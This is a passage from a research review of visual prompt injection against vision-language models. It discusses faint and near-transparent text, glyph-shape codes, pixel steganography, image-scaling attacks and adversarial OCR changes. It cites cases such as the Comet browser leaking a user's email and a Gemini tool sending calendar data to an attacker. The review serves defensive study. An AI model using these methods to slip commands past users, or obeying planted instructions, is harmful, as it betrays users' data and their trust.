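For the most recent relevant test, reported in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues made 300 images with Decoy Font, a typeface in which thin, sharp outlines spell one phrase and soft shading spells another. The font's designer had tried many techniques to find one that AI models would not easily solve, according to Dezeen's *Decoy Font by Mixfont* (2026).

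Ten volunteers read 99.7% of the outlined phrases and 96.3% of the shaded ones. The six VLMs read most of the outlined phrases but never more than 1% of the shaded ones, even when they were told in the prompt that there was a second phrase and how to look for it. Sometimes a model got a few of the shaded letters right and filled in the rest with a plausible guess. More often it made up a phrase unrelated to the real one.

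When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared, and the models read between 93.7% and 100% of the shaded phrases. So the sharper outlines seem to have kept the models from reading the softer shaded text at full size.

This test covers newer models than either font benchmark, including GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, though their makers have already released stronger ones. It used only one typeface and ten volunteers. A message coded in glyph shapes should be even harder for a VLM to read, because it isn't made of readable letters at any size.

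### The missing codebook

Suppose a future VLM could distinguish every variant perfectly. It still couldn't read the message without the codebook.

For example, suppose each letter of the word "cat" comes in two versions, A and B, and the page shows "c" in version A, "a" in version B and "t" in version A. To turn this into bits, the reader has to know whether version A means 0 or 1 for each letter. With two possibilities for each of the three letters, there are eight possible codebooks, and each gives a different message, from 000 to 111. Nothing on the page makes any of these messages more likely than the others.

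A longer text is less difficult to decode because its letters repeat. Someone who suspected a code could look for patterns, as people do with newspaper cryptograms. But they would first have to sort every letter by version, then work out how the designer had divided the text into blocks and converted numbers into words. Nothing in a request to summarize a bank statement would prompt a VLM to attempt this.

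The sender therefore has to get the key to the model. The key is itself an instruction, since it tells the model to compare letter shapes and explains what each shape means. If the sender prints it on the page in ordinary type, people can see it. If the sender hides it, for instance in faint text, the sender already has a working way to give the model hidden instructions, and the letter-shape code would at most disguise what the final command says.

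Showing the model examples instead of a rule may not work well either. Li and colleagues gave six VLMs pictures of single letters to compare with the test image, as a person might do to identify a font. Increasing the number of examples from one to six raised accuracy by less than four percentage points.

Published cases of models decoding hidden messages fit this argument. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) and *Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models* (2025) both report that models decoded messages in images, but in both studies the user openly supplied the key. Users who jailbreak a model, meaning they try to get past its safety rules, can supply the key because they write the prompt, whereas the attacker in an indirect prompt injection controls only the page.

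The closest direct test of the argument used text, not images. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid instructions in ordinary-looking text using Unicode characters that don't show on screen, and collected 8,308 responses from five models. Telling a model how to decode the characters raised its compliance rate by as much as 95 percentage points, so models that didn't comply often just didn't know how to decode the message.

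Graves' results also suggest an exception for models that learned part of the key in training, since OpenAI's models were better at one of the two encoding schemes and Anthropic's at the other. Such learning is plausible for invisible Unicode characters, because the standard that defines them is public and a model that takes in text receives their exact codes. A model reading letter shapes from a private codebook would have neither advantage. This argument would weaken if one glyph-shape code became a widely documented standard, or if an attacker could tamper with a model's training data.

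### Models that analyse images with code

All the tests of fonts and altered words measure what a model can perceive by itself. Some VLMs can also write and run programs that process an image, so the scores could be misleading for those models.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning*, built 30 types of task that nobody could solve by looking, such as finding exactly how many pixels part of a photograph has moved. GPT-5.6-luna got less than 30% right when it could only reason in words, and 43% with a Python interpreter. Its score rose to 67% after it practised on examples, studied its own failed programs and wrote notes for itself. A smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 9%, 33% and 56% in the same three conditions.

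Yang and colleagues noticed that a model often names the right procedure immediately but gives the wrong answer, because it can't carry out the procedure in words. Comparing hundreds of letter outlines is such a task. A VLM with a code interpreter could crop out every "a" on a page and group the crops by shape, much as FontCode's decoder does, so its difficulty telling fonts apart would matter less.

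A model that came across a secret code would still lack the key. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the prompt told the model what to compute, and the model could check its programs against known answers during practice. It would have neither kind of help with a secret code. If a model did search a page for hidden patterns, it would probably be because its user had asked it to check the page, and finding one might then expose the attack. However, Graves found that models with tools were much more likely to follow invisible instructions in text, so results from models without tools shouldn't be treated as a limit on what models with tools can do.

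### A claim that models decode hidden pixels

Pathade (2025) claims in *Invisible Injections* that VLMs followed instructions hidden in images by steganography, the practice of concealing a message inside something ordinary. The codebook argument implies that this should be very unlikely. The instructions were encoded in the image data, not written as faint words or altered letters. Pathade stored them in tiny changes to pixel values, in the frequency components that describe an image's detail, or in changes computed by a neural network. The models received no key, but Pathade hypothesized that their vision encoders would extract the text by accident.

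Pathade reports that the hidden prompts succeeded 24.3% of the time overall, and 31.8% of the time with the neural network method. Among three commercial models, the success rate was 14.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16.2% for GPT-4V and 18.3% for Gemini Pro Vision. Open models were more vulnerable, with MiniGPT-4 following 36.8% of the hidden prompts.

The way Pathade measured success makes these rates hard to interpret. An automated check looked for keywords and for similarity in meaning between the response and the hidden prompt. The lowest of three levels of success was a subtle influence that only careful analysis would reveal, and Pathade doesn't say how many successes were at this level. A model's answers vary even without a hidden prompt, so a loose enough test will detect influence where there is none.

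The control, a set of harmless hidden prompts, had a success rate of 2.1%. Pathade takes this as proof that the other successes weren't flukes, but a model that could read hidden text should follow a harmless request at least as readily as a harmful one. A more informative control would have been the same images with nothing hidden in them, scored for the same keywords.

Other results are just as puzzling. Instructions printed visibly on the image succeeded only 8.2% of the time, about a third of the rate for hidden ones. It is hard to see why a model would follow instructions more often when it had to decode them than when it could simply read them. The simplest of the three methods, which changes the last bits of pixel values, still succeeded 11.2% of the time after compression, added noise and resizing. Such treatment would normally destroy the message, and Pathade describes the method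 as vulnerable to compression.

Pathade's reporting also has discrepancies. Pathade says the study covered eight models but gives rates for seven. The combination of all three hiding methods did worse than the neural network alone, yet Pathade calls the methods synergistic. In another test, 150 people picked out the altered image 54.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.4% to 57.0%). That interval excludes 50%, but Pathade says the result doesn't differ significantly from chance.

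No one appears to have published a replication. İncidelen and colleagues cite the finding as background without testing it. The commercial models that Pathade used are now several generations old, and no one seems to have run a similar test on their successors. Without a replication that includes images with no hidden message, Pathade's results are weak evidence that a VLM can decode anything without a key.

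## Which hidden words do models read although people overlook them?

Faint text is ordinary writing in a colour so close to the background that people overlook it. The letters keep their usual shapes, so any VLM that can read a printed page needs no codebook to decode them. Whether the model reads the message depends mostly on how little contrast it can detect.

A model's limit can differ from a person's because they receive different inputs. A digital image stores the brightness of each pixel as a whole number, usually from 0 to 255, and a colour image has three such numbers per pixel. If faint letters differ from the page by a few steps, a screenshot records the difference exactly. A person sees the image only after a display has turned those numbers into light, so screen brightness, reflections, viewing distance and eyesight all affect whether the letters show.

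Software may shrink or compress a screenshot before a VLM processes it, vision encoders lose some detail, and in some experiments models have missed small or faint text. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate when they write that VLMs process all the pixel information in a screenshot "indiscriminately".

### The Comet disclosure

Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask an assistant about it. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that the assistant would follow instructions that users could hardly see. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

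*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, a blog post by the developer Simon Willison that borrows the original disclosure's title, describes a demonstration using a web page that contained very faint instructions. The user took a screenshot of the page with Comet and only asked who the author was. The assistant treated the faint text as commands and used its browser tools to carry them out. The commands were to find the user's email address in their Perplexity account and pass it to an outside website.

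Chaikin and Sahib trace the failure to how Comet assembled the model's input. It extracted the text from the picture and gave it to the language model without distinguishing it from the user's question. They thought Comet might have used OCR to extract the text, but couldn't check because Comet isn't open source.

This gap limits what the case shows about VLMs. If a separate OCR program read the faint words, the demonstration shows how sensitive that program is to contrast, and the VLM may never have received the picture. The OCR program would also have passed the command to the VLM as text, and Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed transcribed commands far more often than commands in page images.

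The disclosure also gives no success rate and describes no test with viewers. It calls the same kind of text hard to see, nearly invisible and imperceptible, which are different claims. It does show that a product already in public use could read and act on text faint enough for a user to miss.

Chaikin and Sahib also tested Fellou, another AI browser, and found that it had some resistance to hidden instructions. But it followed visible instructions on a page when the user had only asked it to go there.

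Brave reported the Comet flaw to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published the details on 21 October. The next day, Perplexity's security team posted about reducing prompt injection in Comet and called the problem unsolved across the industry, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Perplexity's earlier statement that a vulnerability was fixed referred to a previous flaw, which Brave had disclosed in August. Willison noted that Brave's post leaves unclear whether Perplexity had dealt with the screenshot flaw. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* covers BrowseSafe, a detector for manipulated web content that Perplexity introduced later.

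### Nearly transparent text on a phone screen

Zhang and colleagues measured reading more directly. Their test app laid a see-through layer of text over the whole screen of an Android phone, so the text appeared in the screenshots that a phone agent takes. They varied the text's opacity, which ranges from zero (invisible) to full (completely hiding the background). They gave each model 20 trials at each of five opacity levels, the strongest ten times as opaque as the faintest. The table shows how many times each model extracted the text.

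| Model | Faintest level | Second faintest | Each of the three stronger levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| GLM-4V | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 18 | 19 | 20 |

Even AutoGLM-Phone, which has only 9 billion parameters, read the faintest text 18 times out of 20. The phrase was harmless and contained no request, so these figures measure only whether the models read it. They are also easier to interpret than Pathade's, because a model is very unlikely to produce a particular phrase it hasn't read.

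The measured success rates are imprecise, so the differences between the six models mean little. A model that really succeeds only 83% of the time still has about a one in forty chance of getting 20 out of 20. Zhang and colleagues also tested only one phrase, so their results don't show how well models read longer messages, smaller type or text on a busier background.

Zhang and colleagues did not test visibility on human viewers. They borrowed their threshold from research on striped patterns, and it seems too high. Under ideal conditions, people can detect such patterns at well under 1% contrast, and black text on a white page would exceed that even at the study's faintest level. Many phone users would probably miss the text, especially on a crowded screen, but the evidence does not support the paper's description of it as "strictly invisible".

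Zhang and colleagues also hid text and pictures in slight differences of colour while keeping the brightness the same, because human eyes are less sensitive to changes in colour than in brightness. Five of the six models could at least sometimes read such text when the colour values differed by only a few steps out of 255. AutoGLM generally needed larger differences.

These results need more caution because the paper describes the test in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the hidden text is the same harmless phrase and the hidden picture is an app's icon. According to a note under the results, the text was direct instructions and the icons were QR codes, which would test different abilities.

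### Text that is too small or too well blended

Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) report less alarming results in *Image-based Prompt Injection*. They wrote commands onto photographs and sent the images to GPT-4-turbo without a user question. A trial succeeded if the model followed the command instead of describing the photograph. Conspicuous text worked in 73% to 100% of trials, depending on the wording.

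Shrinking the text made the commands work much less often, even though its colour still stood out. Nagaraja and colleagues took the eight commands that had worked at least 90% of the time and made 800 attempts at each of five small sizes. The success rate was 0% at the smallest size and rose to 1%, 10%, 27% and 38% as the text got larger.

Blending the text into the photograph also made the injection less reliable. An approach that based the letters' colour on the picture behind them succeeded in at most 25% of trials. The most successful configuration reached 64%, still well below the rate for conspicuous text.

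This experiment measured how often the model obeyed commands, so a failure could mean that it didn't read the command or that it read the command and ignored it. With the smallest text, it is much more likely that the model didn't read the command. GPT-4-turbo obeyed the same commands nearly every time when they were large, and a smaller font shouldn't make a model less likely to follow a command it has read.

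Zhang and colleagues' models may have read almost everything partly because most of them are newer than GPT-4-turbo, and because a model can read a phrase without being diverted by it. The background probably matters too. On a plain screen, a slight difference in brightness can only be the text, while in a photograph of grass or gravel, neighbouring pixels already differ by more than that. Documents are mostly blank paper, so a bank statement resembles the phone screen more than the photographs. Hidden text is harder to read in a scan than in a screenshot, though, because the paper's texture and the scanner's noise can blur a faint difference.

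A direct comparison would need the same models to read the same words on both kinds of background. None of these studies includes one.

### Reading on request

Whether a model reads faint text may also depend on what its user asks. In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested reading in isolation. They put short commands on images, asked models to output only the instruction in the image, and counted exact matches as correct. They then hid the commands by making them partly transparent or drawing them in nearly the same colour as a plain background. Most models still read them at a high rate, especially on the plain backgrounds.

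Cheng and colleagues describe the concealed text as nearly imperceptible and illustrate it with example images. This is hard to accept for the transparent version, because its opacity was about five times the level that Zhang and colleagues took as the limit of human vision. It was even higher than the opacity of text that Zhang and colleagues admit people can see if they look closely. The versions on plain backgrounds are better evidence, since their letters differed from the background by only a few steps.

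The models did worse when the user asked about something other than the hidden words. In the main experiment, the user asked about an object in the picture, for example its colour, and the planted command told the model to give a fixed answer. Qwen2.5-VL-72B followed the command 90.3% of the time at full opacity and 49.0% at the lowest opacity tested. For LLaVA-v1.6-72B, the rate fell from 68.8% to 24.7%.

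Faint text therefore makes an attack less effective even if a model can read the text on request. A prompt that asks for the instruction in an image reveals that there is one and makes finding it the whole task. In a real attack, the user wants a summary or an answer and doesn't know that the page contains a hidden instruction. Zhang and colleagues' near-perfect scores may likewise overstate how often a phone agent would notice such text while doing another task. Cheng and colleagues didn't separate the possible causes of the drop, so the models may have missed the commands, or read them but given them less weight.

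### Small models that read but don't follow

Models can read a command in an image without following it. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025), a project at ETH Zurich, began with plainly visible commands on a picture of a tiger. Every model could report what the text said, down to PaliGemma with 3 billion parameters, but the open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer followed neither command. LLaVA-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and the GPT-4 models followed the simpler command, and only the GPT-4 models followed the harder one.

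Cheng and colleagues found much the same effect of size with thousands of images, which is stronger evidence than a single picture. Their smaller models often read the text accurately but hardly ever obeyed it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the command in 0.3% of trials, compared with about 90% for the 72-billion-parameter version. But InternVL-v2.5 followed about 26% of commands with 38 billion parameters and about 2% with 78 billion, so training must matter as well as size.

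Zhu then made the text fainter by limiting how much any pixel could change. The test used 500 photographs of cats and dogs, and LLaVA-Next-72B had to pick each animal's breed from four options. It got 91% right without an attack. The hidden text named one of the wrong breeds, and the attack succeeded if the model chose that breed. Zhu compared this with adversarial changes, which are wordless pixel patterns computed to mislead a model.

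| Limit on how much a pixel could change | Faint text | Best computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 37.6% | 7.8% |
| Twice the strictest | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| Four times the strictest | 76.6% | 12.6% |

Relaxing the limit doubled the success rate of faint text, which fits the other evidence that models miss more words as contrast falls. For faint text, this table shows the best result Zhu got at each limit after trying several text sizes and numbers of repetitions, so an attacker who couldn't test them all against the target would probably do worse.

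The comparison isn't entirely fair to the computed patterns. Calculating them on a model as large as LLaVA-Next-72B would have taken too much computing power, so Zhu used a smaller model or the vision encoder that the two models share. The comparison still shows that words have a practical advantage, because a computed pattern depends on details of the model it was made for, while a sentence can work on any model that reads it and tends to follow instructions in images.

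Limiting pixel changes doesn't guarantee that people will miss the text, because the same change can be invisible in a busy area and easy to see on a plain one. Zhu says the text in one example is "really hard to notice", but no viewers checked this.

### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Trail of Bits found a way to hide words in a picture so that they become legible when software shrinks the picture before passing it to the model. The model can then read them as ordinary text, so the method doesn't rely on the model's sensitivity to contrast.

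Trail of Bits compares shrinking an image to copying a patterned ribbon by grabbing pieces at regular intervals as it goes past. If the pattern changes faster than the hand can grab, the copy may look nothing like the ribbon. Someone who knows how the sampling works can design an image that shows something different when it is shrunk.

Images that show something different when scaled down are older than VLMs. *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) describes how researchers showed in 2019 that a picture of sheep could turn into a wolf when scaled down. A weaker version of this effect let İncidelen and colleagues' models read the shaded phrases in Decoy Font once the images were small.

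In August 2025, Trail of Bits reported that the method worked on six systems: Gemini's command-line tool, web interface and programming interface, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI assistant Genspark. In one demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking image, and the tool sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. It did not ask for confirmation because it was connected to an automation service whose settings approved every action in advance.

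Trail of Bits gives no success rates. Its researchers had to work out which method each system used to shrink images before attacking it. That makes the attack harder to spread through a public web page, whose author doesn't know which assistant will visit, and more practical against a single popular product.

According to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a brief summary from an investment service, Google acknowledged the findings but didn't consider them a vulnerability in the default configuration, because the attack requires a user to override safety settings. The summary mentions no change to Google's products. Google's reply is a reasonable answer to the calendar demonstration, since a request for confirmation might have stopped it, but it doesn't address the model receiving a different picture from the one the user saw. Someone who asks Gemini to describe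 an image could still get an answer influenced by words they never saw, even if no tool is involved.

Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images, and show users a preview of exactly what the model receives. The preview would expose text that appears when an image is shrunk, but it would do little against faint text, which would be just as faint there.

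### Faint text compared with glyph-shape codes

Faint text and glyph-shape codes have opposite strengths. The table sets them against the four conditions that a hidden instruction must meet.

| Condition | Faint text | Glyph-shape code |
|---|---|---|
| People overlook it | Plausible, but inferred from vision research and example images | Supported by one small test of FontGuard's one-bit version |
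| It survives capture | Survives phone screenshots; small or closely blended text often fails | Newer codes' own decoders recover about 97% to 99% of bits from screenshots of 12-point type |
| The model recovers the words | Six VLMs did so in 18 to 20 of 20 trials at the faintest level | No published test, and the model would need a key |
| The model acts on them | Shown in Comet and in experiments, at widely varying rates | No published test |

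Glyph-shape codes are harder to notice than faint text. A reader who suspects faint text can often reveal it by turning up the page's contrast. Zhang and colleagues suggest that phone agents do this automatically, though they expect only partial protection. With a glyph-shape code, higher contrast just makes the letters darker. The altered letters look like ordinary type unless the reader can compare them with the standard font, and even then the differences are slight.

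If a few letters of a faint sentence disappear, a reader can usually fill them in from the rest. VLMs do something similar. Lee and colleagues saw models restore scrambled words to their originals. This tendency makes a glyph-shape code harder to read, because a model that treats irregular letters as normal ones discards the differences that hold the message. If part of the code is damaged, only its built-in error correction can recover the missing part.

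Faint text has its clearest advantage in the third condition. A stranger can put a faint sentence on a web page without knowing which model will process the page, and many VLMs will be able to read it. A glyph-shape code would work only if the model already had the codebook and some reason to apply it.

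## Can small changes to letters make a model read different words?

Small changes to letters can make a model read different words if the attacker has a copy of the model. Researchers have made an OCR program read "hire" as "fire" and made document models give false answers about invoices, using pages that people could still read. But making a model misread a page is much easier than making it read particular words, and nobody appears to have published a case of a model following an instruction conveyed only by altered letters.

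### How an adversarial change works

Someone who has a VLM's weights, the values it learned in training, can calculate which way to shift each pixel of an image to push the output towards an error. One tiny shift has almost no effect, but thousands chosen this way add up, whereas random ones mostly cancel out. A person looking at the image may see a little grain, or nothing unusual.

An adversarial change works because of how a particular model processes pixels, so another model may read the same page correctly. Unlike a glyph-shape code or faint text, it contains no hidden message to recover.

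An attack is white-box if the attacker has full access to the model, and black-box if the attacker can only submit images and look at the answers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their main models, but an attacker can still compute a change on an open model and try it on a closed one. If the change also works there, researchers say that the attack transfers.

### Words misread as their opposites

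In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) describe a white-box attack on Tesseract, a widely used free OCR program. They picked 120 pairs of words with similar spellings and opposite meanings, and altered the image of one word in each pair so that Tesseract would output the other. In 14 of 16 fonts, this worked for at least 90% of the words. The lowest success rate was 79%, in Courier.

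They also altered whole pages from a public collection of Hillary Clinton's emails. In one email, Tesseract read the date of a dinner as Thursday, May 21 instead of Tuesday, May 19, and the sender's name as Jerry instead of Terry. In another, it read that the United States was going to decrease its forces in Afghanistan, rather than increase them. Both misreadings are normal English, so a spelling checker would find no errors.

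Errors like these can cause further errors in any program that relies on the OCR output. One program had correctly classified 250 film reviews as positive or negative, but it misclassified all of them when given Tesseract's reading of the altered images. The researchers had picked reviews for which they already knew the substituted words would change the program's classification.

The attack worked only when the false word looked fairly similar to the real one. Because Tesseract reads a line at a time, an altered word that fooled it in one document might not fool it when pasted into another. The images didn't fool an older version of Tesseract. They also didn't fool another program, OCRopus, which turns every pixel black or white before reading and so erases almost the entire change.

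Other researchers soon tried to hide the changes better or fool more systems. *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems* (2020) disguised the changes as watermarks on Chinese text, and some of the images fooled Tesseract even though they were made without any access to it. Xu et al., in *What Machines See Is Not What They Get*, attacked five models that read text in everyday scenes and tested their method on Baidu's commercial OCR service.

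### Marks that people can read past

Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, added visible accents, dots and similar marks to letters. Unicode allows these marks on any letter. A program tried different combinations and kept those that did the most harm to a model's output. This search requires no access to the model's weights.

Five marks were enough to cause large errors. Microsoft's OCR model, TrOCR, read the unmarked sentences almost perfectly but got about 12 characters wrong in each marked one. The accuracy of a classifier that identified abusive comments from TrOCR's output fell from 87.6% to 31.8%. A translation model that works directly on pictures of text dropped from 57.9 to 24.5 on a common measure of translation quality.

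Boucher and colleagues surveyed 194 Mechanical Turk workers to check that people could still understand the text. Participants retyped short marked sentences without the marks, and between 93.3% and 97.9% got each reported sentence right. They also judged whether 12 marked sentences were abusive. At least 93% agreed with the reference label on 11 of them, and 80.4% agreed on the other, a mild insult about a band, which people might reasonably label either way.

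This is good evidence that people can read the sentences, but it doesn't show whether they would notice the marks, because participants were told to leave them out. The survey also had no unmarked sentences for comparison, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the marks caused.

Boucher and colleagues recommend deleting such marks from text before a program draws it as an image. This would fully block their attack on systems that receive text as character codes, but it wouldn't help with a screenshot or scan, where the marks are already pixels.

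### Three outcomes behind one success rate

Papers on adversarial changes usually report an attack success rate, but they use the term for different outcomes. In some, the attack succeeds if the model garbles the page or gives any wrong answer to a question. In others, the model has to give the wrong answer that the attacker chose. For prompt injection, the model has to carry out a planted instruction.

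A high rate of garbled reading is weak evidence that prompt injection would work, because any misreading counts toward that rate, while prompt injection requires the particular misreading that produces the attacker's chosen answer or command.

### Garbling a page

The strongest results for documents come from Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*. They repeated a word across each page as a watermark, then changed only the brightness of pixels inside its letters. The attacker needed full access to the part of the model that processes images, but didn't have to know what the user would ask.

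The test used 5,349 questions about 1,285 pages. With the computed watermark on the page, Qwen2.5-VL gave a wrong or irrelevant answer, or none, to 96.8% of the questions it had answered correctly on the clean page. For InternVL2.5, the figure was 71.9%. An ordinary watermark in the same position caused failures on 4.0% of these questions for Qwen and 8.9% for InternVL. Random changes of about the same strength harmed Qwen only slightly more than the ordinary watermark did, and InternVL no more, so the damage came from the computed pattern. In one example, Qwen gave a figure of 100,000,000 pounds where the correct answer was 26,761.

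Han and colleagues also attacked MinerU2.5, a program that converts page images into structured text. They scored how much its output differed from the correct text, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The average score rose from 0.06 with an ordinary watermark to 0.84 with the altered one.

This happened mostly because MinerU failed to locate the content correctly, not because it misread letters. MinerU first locates the text, tables and formulas on a page and then reads each one. When the researchers gave it the locations from a clean page, it read the altered page almost normally, with a score of 0.07. When they gave it a clean page with the locations it had found on the altered one, it read badly, with a score of 0.84. On 37 of the 200 altered pages in this test, MinerU found nothing to read. This is roughly what one would expect, since the attack targeted the locating step.

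Fifteen volunteers rated how readable the pages were. They said they could read all of the original text in about 98% of cases, whether the watermark was ordinary or altered. Nobody asked them whether the watermark looked strange.

An attacker without access to the model's internals has a much harder task. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked DeepSeek-OCR using only the text it returned. The attack failed on all nine pages in their pilot test. However, success required the output to have almost nothing in common with the original reading, so a half-garbled page would have counted as a failure.

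The attack did work on a demonstration page that Sun and colleagues left out of their count. DeepSeek-OCR started repeating itself and produced 27,411 characters instead of 7,775, including pieces of its own prompt. One hand-picked page can't show how often this would happen, and the researchers hadn't yet measured how much the model's output varies when it reads the same clean page repeatedly.

Models can also misread text that nobody altered to fool a specific model. In *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025), researchers cut up the characters of 100 Chinese idioms and recombined the pieces. People could still read the idioms, but VLMs often produced unrelated or incoherent text. *ArmorOCR* (2026) introduces a large benchmark of text that people can read but models overlook or misread, and reports that extra training improves the models' performance on it.

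### Getting a chosen wrong answer

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tried for both a garbled and a chosen description with the same four open VLMs. They used photographs instead of text and had full access to each model's vision encoder. Their attack made the models describe a photograph wrongly at least 93% of the time. It made them give a description of the attacker's choice much less often:

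| Model | Any wrong description | The chosen description |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | about 99.8% | 41% to 47% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99% to 100% | 26% to 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 94% to 98% | 9% to 25% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93% to 97% | about 2% |

A language model judged whether two descriptions matched, so some of those marked wrong may be harmless rewordings, but that couldn't account for a gap this large. Allowing bigger changes to the image barely helped with Phi-3.5-Vision, which suggests that some models are hard to steer this way.

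The best evidence that an attacker can choose a model's answer about a document comes from Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*. They altered 1,000 invoices and similar documents to make two models, Pix2Struct and Donut, answer a question with an exact phrase the researchers had chosen. With changes spread over the whole page, the attack worked nearly 100% of the time on Pix2Struct and just under 80% on Donut. Answers to other questions about the same document mostly stayed the same, which would make such a forgery harder to notice.

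Pintore and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the model and advance knowledge of the question. An attacker might know the question if a company uses the same one to extract the total from every invoice, but wouldn't know what a person chatting with an assistant will ask. Altering a page to spoil several answers didn't spoil the answers to other questions, although the researchers had hoped it would. Controlling several answers at once was also harder than controlling one, and the success rate on Donut was close to zero with just two questions.

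The two models are also far smaller than the VLMs in common use, and neither was especially good at reading these documents before the attack. In the single-question test, the chosen answer was apparently always the same stock phrase saying there was no answer. Pintore and colleagues say the method would extend to any text, including false amounts of money, but they didn't test this.

Sun and colleagues tried to change chosen details on Chinese pages and failed. The attacks in their pilot didn't alter the output. In a separate demonstration, the model never produced the requested phrase, but it left out most of the page.

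### Getting a model to follow an instruction

None of these document studies tested whether a model would act on a planted instruction. Pintore and colleagues mention that a forged answer could contain a hidden command for another AI system, which would be an indirect prompt injection. But the second system would receive the command as ordinary text, and the forgery would only be a way to deliver it.

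The closest published result uses pictures. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Covert Triggered dual-Target Attack made models produce a chosen sentence in 74% to 82% of trials with GPT-4o, 79% to 81% with Gemini-2.5, 53% to 58% with GPT-5 and 2% to 7% with Claude-4.5.

Those are high rates for closed models, but an answer could count as "producing" the chosen sentence while only loosely resembling it. A language model scored the similarity between the two from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.3 counted as a success. GPT-4o averaged only 0.34 when describing pictures, so many of its answers must have resembled the sentence loosely or not at all. It averaged 0.82 when answering questions, but there the chosen sentence was a brief rejection of all the available options, which passes for an answer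 more easily than most commands would.

Ding and colleagues also relied partly on faint text, which they placed over the picture along with the computed pattern. Without the text, the success rate for descriptions on GPT-4o fell from 74% to 54%. Although they call the attack prompt injection, the models only had to output a sentence, and none used a tool or took any other action.

The table lists the most demanding outcome that each study achieved.

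| Study | Material | Attacker's access | Most demanding outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Shmatikov | Words and pages | Full | Chosen wrong words |
| Boucher and colleagues | Short texts | Outputs only | Garbled or wrong reading |
| Pintore and colleagues | Invoices | Full, with the question known | Chosen wrong answer |
| Zini and colleagues | Photographs | Full access to the vision encoder | Chosen wrong description, in a minority of trials |
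| Sun and colleagues | Pages | Output text only | Garbled reading, on a demonstration page |
| Han and colleagues | Pages | Full access to the vision part | Garbled reading and arbitrary wrong answers |
| Ding and colleagues | Pictures | None to the closed models | Chosen sentence, loosely scored |

### Transfer between models

Most attackers don't have the weights of the model they want to fool, so they often need an attack computed on one model to work on another. Han and colleagues tested this by computing watermarks on one model and trying them on others. The percentages are the second model's failure rates on questions it had answered correctly from the clean page.

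| Computed on | Tried on | Ordinary watermark | Altered watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 (Mistral version) | LLaVA-v1.6 (Vicuna version) | 24.2% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | The 2B version of InternVL | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The 3B version of Qwen | 6.1% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B | 9.5% | 12.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.2% | 11.4% |

The watermarks often worked on models closely related to the original but had little effect on models with a different design. An attacker who knows that a company uses a modified open model could therefore have some success, but one who posts a document online for unknown assistants to read probably wouldn't.

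Attacks on photographs transfer much better. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026; an MLLM is a model that handles both text and images) presents an attack that makes a model describe a different picture from the one it received. Its success rate averaged 66.7% across five closed models: three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. Claude-4.5's resistance to Ding and colleagues' attack therefore may not mean that Claude models generally resist such attacks.

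These rates also depend heavily on how closely the description has to match. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), with a strict similarity threshold of 0.9 out of 1, the attack succeeded only 3.3% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 15.0% of the time on the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.6. The 15.0% was the highest rate for any closed model at that threshold.

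This matters more for text than for photographs. If a model describes a picture of a dog as a lamp, the attack has worked, whatever the exact words. To change a date or an amount on a page, the attacker has to control individual characters, and an approximate result is useless. The high rates for photographs are therefore weak evidence that anyone could make a closed model misread chosen words.

### Resizing, compression and scanning

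When Han and colleagues shrank pages to at most 1,280 pixels on the longer side, their watermarks lost most of their effect on Qwen. Its failure rate in this test fell from 97.6% to 16.6%, compared with 9.1% for an ordinary watermark. InternVL's failure rate fell only from 72.0% to 48.9%. InternVL cuts every page into tiles of a fixed size, which may be why resizing made less difference.

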